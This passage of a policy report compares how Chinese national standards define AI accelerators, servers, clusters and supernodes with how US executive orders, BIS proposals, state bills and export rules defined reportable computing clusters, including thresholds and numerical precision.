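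Server counts are still useful in inspections. An inspector can count racks and trays without opening them, then estimate total TPP by multiplying by the number of accelerators the manufacturer lists for each model and by the TPP of each accelerator. The inspector could open a small sample of trays to check whether they contain the listed chips.

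## How Chinese national standards define AI hardware

Chinese national standards define AI accelerators, servers and clusters by their function, without setting a minimum speed or size. A cluster could consist of two linked accelerators or 100,000. The standards give manufacturers and buyers common terms and tests, whereas US export rules have to separate products that need a licence from those that don't. Chinese officials do measure capacity when they plan new data centres, usually in exaflops (10^18 operations per second), but the amount of hardware an exaflop represents depends on the numerical precision of the operations.

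### Who writes the standards and when they bind

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China issue national standards, but companies, universities and state institutes draft them. The China Electronics Standardization Institute and Huawei helped draft most of the AI hardware standards. Foreign companies also take part. For example, the Chinese subsidiaries of Intel and AMD helped draft the tests for AI servers.

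Chinese national standards can be mandatory (prefix GB), recommended (GB/T) or guidance only (GB/Z). Few are mandatory. Of the 515 documents SAMR approved in one batch in October 2026, 10 were mandatory, 466 were recommended and 39 were guidance, according to 钛媒体's *一批重要国家标准发布，涉及高新技术、传统产业、安全生产等*.

Industry associations can also publish group standards, which carry the prefix T and which companies can choose to adopt. Associations had published more than 131,000 by August 2026, according to the state television report *从“指南”到“规范” 新国标为团体标准化工作提出明确要求* (央视新闻, 2026). New technologies often get a group standard first, which can later become a national one.

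Contracts and laws can make a GB/T standard compulsory, and other standards can cite one. Beijing's economy and information technology bureau cites one in *人工智能算力中心建设规范*, its draft standard for new AI computing centres. Under the draft, servers for AI training and inference (running a trained model) "shall" meet GB/T 42018, a national specification for AI computing resources. The draft is itself only a recommended local standard, so a builder would have to comply only if a buyer put the draft standard in a tender or an official made it a condition of approval.

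National plans also give the standards some influence. In 2024, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and three other agencies issued guidelines for AI standards. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* called for more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026, with planned subjects including accelerator cards, AI servers and large computing clusters. The agencies mainly wanted to help the industry grow, which probably explains why the definitions have no thresholds.

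### Accelerators, cards and servers

SAMR's *GB/T 41867-2022* (2022), a terminology standard that took effect in May 2023, defines the basic vocabulary. The English versions of this and related standards are commercial translations, some of them drafts, so details may differ from the Chinese.

This standard defines an accelerator as an integrated circuit that can carry out the calculations of AI applications and has an internal design suited to AI algorithms. The H100 and H20 qualify, and on a plain reading the AI processor in a phone does too. General-purpose processors are harder to classify because some now contain circuits for multiplying matrices.

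SAMR's *GB/T 45280-2025* (2025) repeats this definition and specifies a common software interface for accelerators from different makers. Gao Linli, an executive at the chip company Moore Threads, said in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) that adapting to a different set of tools for each vendor costs developers too much.

SAMR's *GB/T 45401.1-2025* (2025), which covers sharing accelerators among tasks, defines several related units:

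- An accelerator card is an add-on device that fits the hardware interface of an AI server. The definition does not specify how many chips a card holds.
- An AI computing unit is the smallest set of components that can perform an AI task, and is usually inside an accelerator or card.
- A computing instance is a virtual object that performs AI tasks.

Anyone who counts hardware has to distinguish physical GPUs from virtual ones. NVIDIA lets operators divide an H100 into up to seven virtual GPUs, so a cloud provider with 100 H100s could offer 700 virtual GPUs.

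GB/T 41867 defines an AI server as one that "can provide high-performance computing power for artificial intelligence applications". It calls a general-purpose server with accelerator cards "AI-compatible" and one specially designed for AI "all-in-one". The main definition could include a server that has only fast general-purpose processors, since these can also run AI models. SAMR's *GB/T 45087-2024* (2024) uses nearly the same definition but adds a note that AI servers contain modules designed specifically for AI, which seems to exclude servers with only general-purpose processors. Neither standard sets a minimum number of accelerators, so a server with one can qualify.

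### Clusters and nodes

GB/T 41867 defines an AI cluster as a collection of AI computing units under unified control. The units can be accelerators, modules or whole servers. The definition sets no conditions on performance, network speed or location, so two servers in the same room or two data centres a thousand kilometres apart would be a cluster if one system controlled them.

The meaning of "unified control" is unclear. Suppose a cloud provider uses one scheduling system to assign 50,000 accelerators to hundreds of unrelated customers. The accelerators form one cluster if unified control means that a single system allocates them, but hundreds of small clusters if it means that they work on the same task.

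Companies that sell computing power can be more specific. Alibaba Cloud's *Terms* for one of its AI services require a cluster's nodes to run the company's own optimisation software and communicate over an 800-gigabit-per-second network. Customers therefore know what they are paying for, but this would not work as a national definition because it depends on one vendor's software.

SAMR's *GB/T 45401.2-2025* (2025) covers work spread across cloud data centres, equipment near users and users' own devices. It defines distributed machine learning as completing the same learning task on different subsystems that communicate over a local or wide-area network. The definition includes both training and inference. China therefore has a standard term for a training run across several sites, whether or not they count as one cluster.

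The word "node" has at least three meanings in these standards. In GB/T 41867, it means a server in an AI cluster. In SAMR's *GB/T 46346-2025* (2025), which covers AI computing centres, a computing node is any device or group of devices that provides computing power, such as an accelerator, a card or a server. In GB/T 45280, a node is a mathematical operation in a graph of a model's calculations. A rule for clusters of 1,000 nodes would cover 8,000 accelerators in H100 servers under the first meaning but might cover only 1,000 under the second.

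GB/T 46346 defines an AI computing centre as a structure or group of structures that can provide AI computing services to multiple users. This definition suits the centres that Chinese local governments have built for shared use. A company's private training site might not qualify unless its own teams count as users. Beijing's draft standard avoids this problem by defining an AI computing centre as a data centre that provides computing power and related services for AI applications.

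### Measuring performance by running models

GB/T 45087 requires testers to run AI models on the machine, whereas a chip's score under US export rules comes from its data sheet. The tests cover training and inference on tasks such as image recognition, recommendation and speech recognition. Like IEEE 2937, the standard applies to single servers, clusters and high-performance computing installations.

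Testers can use closed or open mode. In AI benchmarks generally, a closed test fixes the model so that the results reflect the system, and an open test lets participants change the model.

The system under test includes the software needed to run the model, so two manufacturers could use identical accelerators and get different scores. This helps buyers, who will use the software too. The standard also has rules for disclosing test code, which should make it harder to get a good score with hidden tricks.

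GB/T 46346 combines specifications and tests to assess whole computing centres. Assessors record the scale of a centre's computing, network and storage equipment. They also evaluate its communication, storage, training and inference performance, and how much of its computing power is available for use. An appendix gives example requirements for different types of centre, but these are not binding, even on those who adopt the standard.

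In November 2026, SAMR approved a guidance document on performance indicators and test methods for AI clusters. According to 第一财经's *《智能计算集群效能指标与测试方法》指导性技术文件发布* (2026), it is the first to provide a unified system for clusters that train and run large models. GB/T 45087 already covered clusters, so the new feature is its focus on large models.

### How much hardware is in an exaflop

SAMR's *GB/T 46572-2025* (2025) defines computing power as the ability to process information, which covers calculation, storage and network capacity. Official totals in exaflops count only calculation. The Beijing government's glossary, *名词解释*, equates one exaflop with about five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, 500,000 mainstream server processors or 2 million mainstream laptops.

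The glossary does not state a precision, but the comparison with Tianhe-2A suggests 32 bits. Tianhe-2A has a peak of about 0.1 exaflops at 64 bits, so five of them would provide only half an exaflop. They would provide a full exaflop at 32 bits if each is twice as fast at that precision. Using 32 bits makes sense for a total that includes general-purpose processors, but AI developers mostly use shorter numbers.

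The number of H100s needed for one exaflop shows how much the precision matters:

| Precision | H100s in one exaflop |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 14,950 |
| 16 bits, dense | 1,011 |
| 8 bits, dense | 505 |
| 8 bits, with sparsity | 253 |

The largest figure is 59 times the smallest. The 32-bit figure is for the chip's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is about as fast as its 64-bit arithmetic.

National targets involve the same uncertainty on a larger scale. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set a target of more than 300 exaflops by 2025, with 35 per cent for AI. If all 300 exaflops came from H100s, China would need about 4.5 million of them if performance were measured at 32 bits, but about 303,000 if it were measured at 16 bits.

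Reporting computing power at different numerical precisions can also give a false impression of growth. China's National Data Administration put the country's AI computing power at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, and MIIT put it at 748 exaflops three months later. China could not have installed that much hardware in one quarter. Most likely, one agency measured at 32-bit precision and the other at 16-bit.

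Product announcements are hard to compare for the same reason. In July 2026 Huawei exhibited a system of 1,024 accelerators at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The news article *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (杨, 2026) gives its speed as 1 exaflop at 8 bits or 2 exaflops at 4 bits. The computer maker Sugon had announced a system of 10,240 accelerators with more than 5 exaflops, but *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统* (李, 2025) does not give the numerical precision.

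Sugon's system has ten times as many accelerators as Huawei's but only about five times as many exaflops, so each accelerator appears to be half as fast. But if Sugon was counting at 16 bits, the accelerators have about the same total processing performance (TPP):

Huawei: 977 trillion operations per second × 8 bits ≈ 7,800

Sugon: 488 trillion operations per second × 16 bits ≈ 7,800

At 8 bits, Sugon's accelerator would have a TPP of only about 3,900. Both calculations assume that the companies stated dense speeds.

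### Supernodes

Huawei's exhibit was a supernode, the Chinese term for a rack-scale system. Zhou Tao, who runs Lenovo's server business in China, told China Daily that Lenovo's version improves efficiency by more than 30 per cent over traditional servers. That is a vendor's figure, and the gain probably depends heavily on the model.

Companies use the label for machines of very different sizes. Alibaba Cloud describes its Panjiu AL128 as a "supernode AI server". Sugon fits 640 accelerators into one cabinet and also sells the scaleX40, a boxed supernode for small and medium-sized systems, according to 白 (2026), in *科技自立自强再添新果!中科曙光scaleX40超节点重磅发布*. Huawei's range is the widest, and GMT8 Press' *Huawei's Xu Zhijun* (2025) lists three sizes:

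| Supernode | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Alibaba Panjiu AL128 | 128 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 |
| Sugon scaleX640 | 640 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | up to 8,192 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 (planned) | up to 15,488 |

The group standard T/CESA 1456-2025 sets technical requirements for "AI supernode servers". The summary in CESA's *28项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2026) lists the parts the standard covers, including the cabinet, compute nodes, switch nodes, interconnect chips, power supply and cooling. The standard treats a supernode as a server that contains several compute nodes. But GB/T 41867 uses "node" for a whole server in a cluster, so the same supernode could count as one server or several.

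In July 2026, Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, and the Global Computing Consortium, an industry group, published a white paper to settle the definition of "supernode". More than 30 organisations contributed to the paper, which identifies three technical features of a supernode. The industry had long lacked a unified definition, according to *算力网系列白皮书之《超节点定义与实践白皮书》发布* (朱 and 赵, 2026), which suggests that the group standard had not settled the matter.

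The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has published its own white paper on supernodes. In 环球网's *上海人工智能实验室发布《超节点技术体系白皮书》*, the head of the team responsible said that Chinese companies had done a lot of scattered work but had no common framework for analysing it. A regulator who wanted to use the word "supernode" would still have to choose a definition and probably add a minimum size.

### What a "100,000-card" cluster means

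Chinese companies often describe their largest systems by the number of "cards", meaning accelerators. Sugon's Dawning 8000, which made its public debut at the Shanghai conference, is China's first domestically produced 100,000-card cluster, according to China Daily. The number of cards is easy to understand, but it does not indicate how fast each one is. This table compares 100,000 accelerators of four types, at 8 bits without sparsity:

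| Accelerator | Exaflops from 100,000 | Equivalent number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 30 | 15,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 98 | 49,000 |
| H100 | 198 | 100,000 |
| GB200 | 500 | 253,000 |

The Huawei figure is based on the 1,024-accelerator system and assumes that its stated speed is for dense computation. A 100,000-card cluster of GB200 accelerators would be about 17 times as fast as one made up of H20s.

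The number can also describe the most accelerators a system could have, rather than how many it has. Sugon said the network for its 10,240-accelerator system could extend to more than 100,000. In September 2026 Huawei announced a data-centre design that can support supernode clusters of that size, according to DoNews' *超节点*. An inspector would therefore have to find out how many accelerators the operator had installed and how many of them worked together.

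Planning advice often specifies both a number of cards and a computing speed. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, advised in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) that training a large foundation model requires a cluster of 10,000 high-end cards with exaflop-level performance. It considered hundreds of petaflops (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop) sufficient for a centre that runs inference or trains smaller models. But 10,000 cards and an exaflop are no longer similar amounts of computing power, since Huawei's system reaches an exaflop at 8-bit precision with about a tenth as many cards.

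CAICT also found that the use of AI computing centres varied widely, and that centres led by local governments or state companies in particular needed to become more useful. A national total in exaflops does not show this, because it counts idle accelerators as if they were running at full speed.

### Whether size creates a legal duty

The GB/T definitions do not require anyone to report a cluster or obtain a licence for it, whatever its size. Such a duty would have to come from a law or regulation. Anyone drafting such a rule could use the terms in GB/T 41867, but would still have to choose a threshold and a precision, and decide whether separate sites count together.

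Chinese planners have mostly treated the size of AI clusters as a goal. The 2026 Government Work Report, which sets out the year's priorities, included very large ones among new infrastructure projects, according to the journal article *国外超大规模智算集群体系结构发展的10个趋势* (2026).

Beijing's draft standard sets a stricter requirement for large centres, which it defines by their energy use. It limits power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. New centres may have a PUE of up to 1.25, but those that use more than 30,000 tonnes of standard coal equivalent a year may not exceed 1.15. A large centre could therefore use at most 15 kilowatts on cooling and other needs for every 100 kilowatts its computing equipment uses.

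By energy content, the threshold of 30,000 tonnes of standard coal is about 244 million kilowatt-hours a year, or an average of 28 megawatts. At a PUE of 1.15, that would leave about 24 megawatts for computing equipment, enough to run about 19,000 H100s in eight-chip servers at full power. If officials instead counted the coal that a power station burns to generate the electricity, the threshold would be about 11 megawatts.

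### Energy efficiency and foreign chips

A limit on PUE does not require efficient chips. If an operator switched to accelerators that used the same power but did half as much work, its PUE would not change. Beijing's draft therefore separately requires operators to use energy-efficient servers, and tower and rack servers must meet GB 43630, a mandatory national standard on server efficiency. The draft also recommends liquid cooling for racks above 20 kilowatts, a sixth of what a GB200 rack uses.

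The *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2025) invited applications for government support to develop technology that makes data centres faster and more energy-efficient.

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, set a more direct limit on chips. The Financial Times reported in March 2025 that the commission was advising companies to use chips that met strict efficiency requirements in new and expanded data centres. The H20 reportedly did not meet those requirements.

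China has also restricted chips by origin. In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The reported rule did not depend on the size of the data centre.

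Beijing's draft standard does not restrict foreign accelerators. It recommends that centres be able to schedule work across accelerators from different makers. However, it requires projects that use domestic technology to support RoCE, a fast way of moving data over Ethernet. The main alternative is InfiniBand, whose dominant supplier is NVIDIA.

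## How the United States defined a computing cluster for reporting

Unlike the Chinese standards, Executive Order 14110 imposed a legal duty based on a cluster's size, requiring owners of large clusters to report them to the Commerce Department. President Biden issued the order in October 2023. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a more detailed reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

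### The interim definition in Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of the order, in the Federal Register (2023), told the Secretary of Commerce to define the clusters that owners had to report and to update the definition regularly. Until then, the duty applied to any cluster that met three conditions:

- Its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- Data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively".
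- Together they had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The order did not define a data centre, so it was unclear whether two neighbouring buildings on one campus counted as one or two.

"Transitively" means that a connection can pass through other machines. If server A connects to server B, and B connects to C, then A and C also count as connected. The word was necessary because no large cluster has a direct cable between every pair of servers. The order did not specify whether 100 gigabits per second was the speed of a single port or a server's total, but this made little difference for AI clusters because an H100 server typically has eight network ports of 400 gigabits per second each.

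An owner could calculate the capacity from data sheets, as with the export-control score for a chip. The order's threshold for models was 10^26 operations in total. A cluster at the limit of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform that many operations at full speed, and 29 days at 40 per cent of its peak. The order therefore covered clusters that could train a reportable model in about a month.

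Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A developer that rented all its computing power probably had no cluster to report, though it had separate duties if it was training a large enough model.

### The threshold in H100s

The order specified neither the precision of the operations nor whether to count sparsity. The number of H100s in a reportable cluster therefore depends on which of the chip's speeds the owner uses. The costs in this table assume $35,000 per accelerator, the figure implied by Pilz and colleagues' estimate for xAI's Colossus:

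| Speed used | Trillion operations per second per chip | H100s needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, dense | 989 | 101,000 | $3.5 billion |
| 8 bits, dense | 1,979 | 50,500 | $1.8 billion |
| 8 bits, with sparsity | 3,958 | 25,300 | $0.9 billion |

The largest number is four times the smallest. The words "for training AI" rule out counting at 64 bits, which would require about 1.5 million H100s, but leave open whether to count at 8 or 16 bits. Most developers trained at 16 bits in 2023, but DeepSeek later used 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy arithmetic in training its V3 model.

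This ambiguity affected Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s in September 2024. Its speed was 9.89 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits, 1 per cent below the threshold, but almost twice the threshold at 8 bits without sparsity. Earlier that year, Meta had announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s, each about 3 per cent below the threshold even at 8 bits with sparsity.

The order also had an odd definition of an operation, which included any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. In programming, an assignment stores a value, so a chip that multiplies two numbers, adds a third and stores the result might perform three operations under this definition, whereas data sheets count two. On that reading, about 33,700 H100s would reach the limit at the dense 8-bit speed. Probably nobody calculated it this way, but a reporting rule with large consequences should be unambiguous.

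BIS already had a measure that avoids the problem of precision, total processing performance (TPP), and had published its formula in the same month as the order. At 8 bits, 10^20 operations per second equals an aggregate TPP of 800 million. If the order had used that figure, the threshold would have been about 50,500 H100s whether the owner counted at 8 or 16 bits.

### How the 2024 proposal changed the definition

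BIS published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It kept the figure of 10^20 but changed most of the conditions around it:

| Condition | Executive order, 2023 | BIS proposal, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data centre | None |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Capacity (operations per second) | 10^20 | More than 10^20 |
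| Sparsity | Not specified | Not counted |
| One multiplication and addition | Not specified | Two operations |
| Precision | Not specified | Not specified |

Without the location condition, machines in several buildings could form one cluster if their network was fast enough, so an owner could no longer avoid reporting just by dividing a cluster between two data centres. But the proposal still required "data center networking", and it did not explain whether a long-distance link between sites would count.

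The new network speed threshold lies between two common port speeds, 200 and 400 gigabits per second. Servers with A100s often use the slower ports and servers with H100s the faster ones. If BIS measured each port separately, a cluster of A100s with the slower ports would not have to be reported, whatever its size. This would exclude few real clusters, because it takes about 160,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits.

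Excluding sparsity removed the lowest of the three H100 figures, 25,300. The remaining two still differed by a factor of two. Newer chips widened the gap again because they can also calculate at 4 bits. These are the numbers of GB200 accelerators needed to reach the threshold, and of the 72-accelerator racks that would hold them:

| Precision (dense) | GB200 accelerators | Racks |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 40,000 | 556 |
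| 8 bits | 20,000 | 278 |
| 4 bits | 10,000 | 139 |

Developers first used 4-bit numbers mainly to run finished models, so an owner could argue that 4-bit speed is irrelevant to the threshold, which concerned AI training. That argument has weakened since NVIDIA's researchers showed in 2025 that they could train a large language model mostly at 4 bits. A threshold that fixed the precision or set the limit in aggregate TPP would have been more durable.

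BIS counted a multiplication and an addition as two operations, as it does in the export controls on chips, but it did not adopt the bit length from those controls.

### What companies would have reported

Under the BIS proposal, a company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was acquiring or building a cluster above the threshold, or planned to do so within six months. The same would have applied to training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Notices would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. For example, a company that planned to open a cluster of 120,000 H100s in August would have had to include it in its April notice, which would have covered plans up to 15 October.

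The first notice only had to identify the activity. BIS would then send questions, which the company had 30 days to answer. It had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. After a quarter with something to report, the company also had to report any new activity or confirm that there was none in each of the next seven quarters.

The list of topics for these questions covered training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), safety tests and other information about the reliability and risks of models. It did not include a cluster's location or total computing power, the two facts that the executive order specifically required cluster owners to report. BIS could still have asked for them, because the list was not exhaustive.

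A similar gap affected existing clusters. The order applied to anyone who "possessed" a large cluster, but the proposed regulation applied to anyone "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. An owner of a completed cluster might therefore have argued that it had nothing to report. But BIS's explanation of the rule shows that it meant to include companies that had already developed such clusters.

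BIS had by then collected information once, through a mandatory survey it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop large models. Companies that answered fully would have had to report only changes.

The duty would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the United States, as well as to organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. It did not expressly cover subsidiaries formed under another country's law. An American company could perhaps have avoided reporting a cluster in Ireland by having an Irish subsidiary build and own it, though BIS might have argued that the parent company was developing it.

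BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that all the new reports together would take 5,000 hours a year. The range of companies may be wide because BIS had not decided which precision to use.

Shepardson's *US proposes requiring reporting for advanced AI, cloud providers* described the proposal as a reporting requirement for AI developers and cloud companies. Cloud companies would have had to report because they owned large clusters, and so would an owner that used its large cluster only for its own research.

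### The debate over the proposal

BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) lists the three subjects on which BIS most wanted views: how often companies should report, how BIS should collect and store the information, and whether the thresholds should change.

Quarterly reports seem frequent enough for clusters, which usually take many months to build. Companies would have had to report their plans six months ahead, so most projects would have appeared in at least one notice before they opened. Storing the reports was a more serious concern, because a list of the country's largest AI clusters, with details of how their owners protect them, would be valuable to a spy or saboteur. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and planned to treat it as confidential under the Defense Production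 Act.

The Defense Production Act lets the president direct industry in support of national defence. Critics of the order, many of them Republicans, objected to using the act for the routine supervision of AI companies. BIS answered that the armed forces and their suppliers would increasingly depend on large AI models, so the government needed to know how many companies could build them and whether the models were safe and reliable.

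BIS's argument is stronger for clusters than for models. The act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of industrial capacity, and a count of large clusters is a fairly ordinary study of that kind. The results of a company's safety tests are harder to describe as industrial capacity.

### Identity checks for cloud customers

Foreign companies can use American clusters without owning them, so the executive order told the Commerce Department to propose rules for American cloud providers. The rules would require providers to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Providers would also have to stop foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers reported such customers.

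Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the order counted a training run here only if it needed more than 10^26 operations, the threshold for models, and took place on a cluster that met all three conditions of the cluster definition. Requiring both was a mistake if the aim was to find every large training run. A customer using 40,000 H100s at 8 bits, at 40 per cent of their peak speed, could perform 10^26 operations in 37 days. The provider would not have had to report it, because 40,000 H100s have only about 79 per cent of the required capacity at that precision.

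BIS proposed the cloud rules in January 2024. Providers would have had to run a programme to verify the identity of foreign customers and their ultimate owners, and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would normally have had 15 days to report a covered training run. The proposal left the technical thresholds for models to a later notice, so it did not settle whether cluster size would matter.

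The order specified the minimum records for resellers: the customer's name and address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, with the times of access. A shell company can supply all of these details, which is presumably why BIS also proposed asking about ultimate owners.

BIS had not finalized these rules when Trump revoked Biden's order. The identity checks were also based on an earlier order, Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed in January 2021, so the revocation did not remove all the authority for them.

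### Bills that copied the definition

California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models, contained a very similar definition. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that were transitively connected by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second, had a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, and could be used to train AI. The bill did not specify the precision of those operations and, like the later BIS proposal, did not require the machines to be in a single data centre.

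SB 1047 did not require owners to report their clusters. Instead, it required operators to check any customer who used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which in the bill's first years meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The operator had to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment and contact details
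- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- keep records of the internet addresses the customer used and the times of access
- store the records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using.

Suppose a customer rented 20,000 H100s for 90 days at $2.50 an hour each. The rental would have cost $108 million, and at 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed the chips would have performed about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The operator would have had to carry out the checks. A customer who rented the same chips for one month would have been well below both limits, but could have rented more from a second provider, possibly without either provider knowing about the other.

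Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller models used in risky settings might be just as dangerous.

Three months later, five US senators led by Mitt Romney put the definition into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It defined a "covered data center" as a set of physically co-located machines with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, "including those connected" by a network of over 100 gigabits per second. The word "including" turned the network condition from a requirement into an example. On a plain reading, a building full of unconnected machines would have qualified if their combined capacity reached the threshold.

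The bill would have required owners to report only their names and the data centre's location, not its computing power. It would also have required companies that sold controlled chips or cloud services to check their foreign customers, including where they would use the product and who ultimately owned them. The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, and it expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

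### After January 2025

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he ordered officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. The duty to report clusters ended, and the BIS proposal lost the instruction it was based on.

The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar surveys if Congress keeps the act's information-gathering powers in force. For now, the most detailed public counts of American clusters come from research groups such as Epoch AI, which rely on satellite images, building permits and company announcements.

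State laws have not defined a computing cluster for reporting either. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also have annual revenue above $500 million. SB 53 mentions a computing cluster only in a plan for a public one that researchers could use. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also use training compute and revenue.

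Under these state laws, a cloud company could own 200,000 H100s and have no duties as long as it trained no large model itself, while a developer that rented the same chips would have to comply. This is reasonable for laws about how developers manage the risks of their models, but a state cannot learn from them where its largest clusters are.

### Federal proposals in 2026

The main federal AI bills of 2026 do not revive cluster reporting. Several apply to models and their developers:

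- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, uses 10^26 operations and annual revenue of more than $50 million, or $500 million for "large" developers.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July, keeps 10^26 operations but adds a test of spending. A large developer must have had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.
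- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act uses no compute threshold. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that it covers models that show, or could be modified to show, high performance on tasks that pose serious risks.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Officials could raise the thresholds as computing became cheaper, but could not lower them if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous.

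Other proposals apply to buildings but measure size by electricity. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, would halt construction of AI data centres and require quarterly government reports on existing ones. Another Warner bill would make large data centres disclose their power and water use. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a House bill on environmental reports.

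The government also uses a power threshold to help builders. In the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order from July 2025, a qualifying project needs more than 100 megawatts of new load. This table converts each threshold into H100s, at 10.2 kilowatts for a server of eight:

| Measure | Power threshold | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Over 20 megawatts | 15,700 |
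| Warner data-centre bill | 25 megawatts or more | 19,600 |
| Barragán and Beyer bill | Over 50 megawatts | 39,200 |
| 2025 permitting order | Over 100 megawatts | 78,400 |

The real numbers would be lower, because cooling and other equipment also use power. The two lowest thresholds would cover smaller sites than Executive Order 14110 did on any reasonable reading. A cluster of 25,300 H100s, the lowest of the order's three figures, needs about 32 megawatts for its servers alone.

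Electricity is easier to verify than computing speed because a utility company meters it, but it is a poor measure of what a site can compute. With 25 megawatts, an operator could run about 15,000 GB200 accelerators, which have nearly twice the combined 8-bit speed of the 19,600 H100s. The threshold in Warner's bill also covers data centres that do no AI work.

Sanders's definition is meant to separate AI sites from others. A site over 20 megawatts counts as an AI site if its operator can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cool the hardware with liquid. Two H100 servers in one rack would need slightly more than 20 kilowatts. A site of any size also counts if its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a term the bill does not define.

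Warner's data-centre bill has a separate definition for its tax rules. An "AI data center" must have at least one GPU, and its owner must use at least 20 per cent of the facility for AI. King & Spalding point out that the bill doesn't explain how to calculate the 20 per cent. The method matters because a few dense racks could use a fifth of a building's power but take up only a small part of its floor.

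The reports would also contain different information. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use* (Edwards, 2026) describes another House bill, the Data Center Oversight Act, which would require operators to disclose their ownership, energy and water use, and effects on customers' bills. Reports under Sanders's bill would cover emissions, noise and wages, among other things. These bills respond mainly to local worries about data centres, and the disclosures listed do not include operations per second or the number of accelerators.

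None of the bills seemed close to passing. *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported in September that Congress was not expected to vote on AI regulation soon. King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ended.

The nearest successor to the cluster threshold is the November 2026 limit in export law on remote access by companies based in China and certain other countries. That limit is 12 million aggregate TPP, about one sixty-seventh of the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second if those operations are 8-bit. However, the rule requires those who export or transfer the chips to have a licence, and Morrison Foerster describe no general duty for American owners to report their clusters.

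## How US export rules count a data centre's computing power

The first US controls on AI chips, in 2022, applied to each chip individually. An exporter compared the total processing performance (TPP) of a chip such as the H100 with the threshold in entry 3A090, and the result was the same for one chip as for 10,000. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to limit quantities as well by setting quotas in aggregate TPP, but it never enforced them. In November 2026, it used aggregate TPP again in a control on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

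Aggregate TPP is simply the sum of the TPP of every chip counted, so the hard part is deciding which chips to count. US rules have variously counted the chips shipped to a country, the chips an operator owns and the chips a customer can use.

### The quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the most powerful chips to any country. BIS wanted to limit quantities because training the most advanced models takes large clusters. If it controlled where companies could build those clusters, it could let smaller numbers of chips go almost anywhere.

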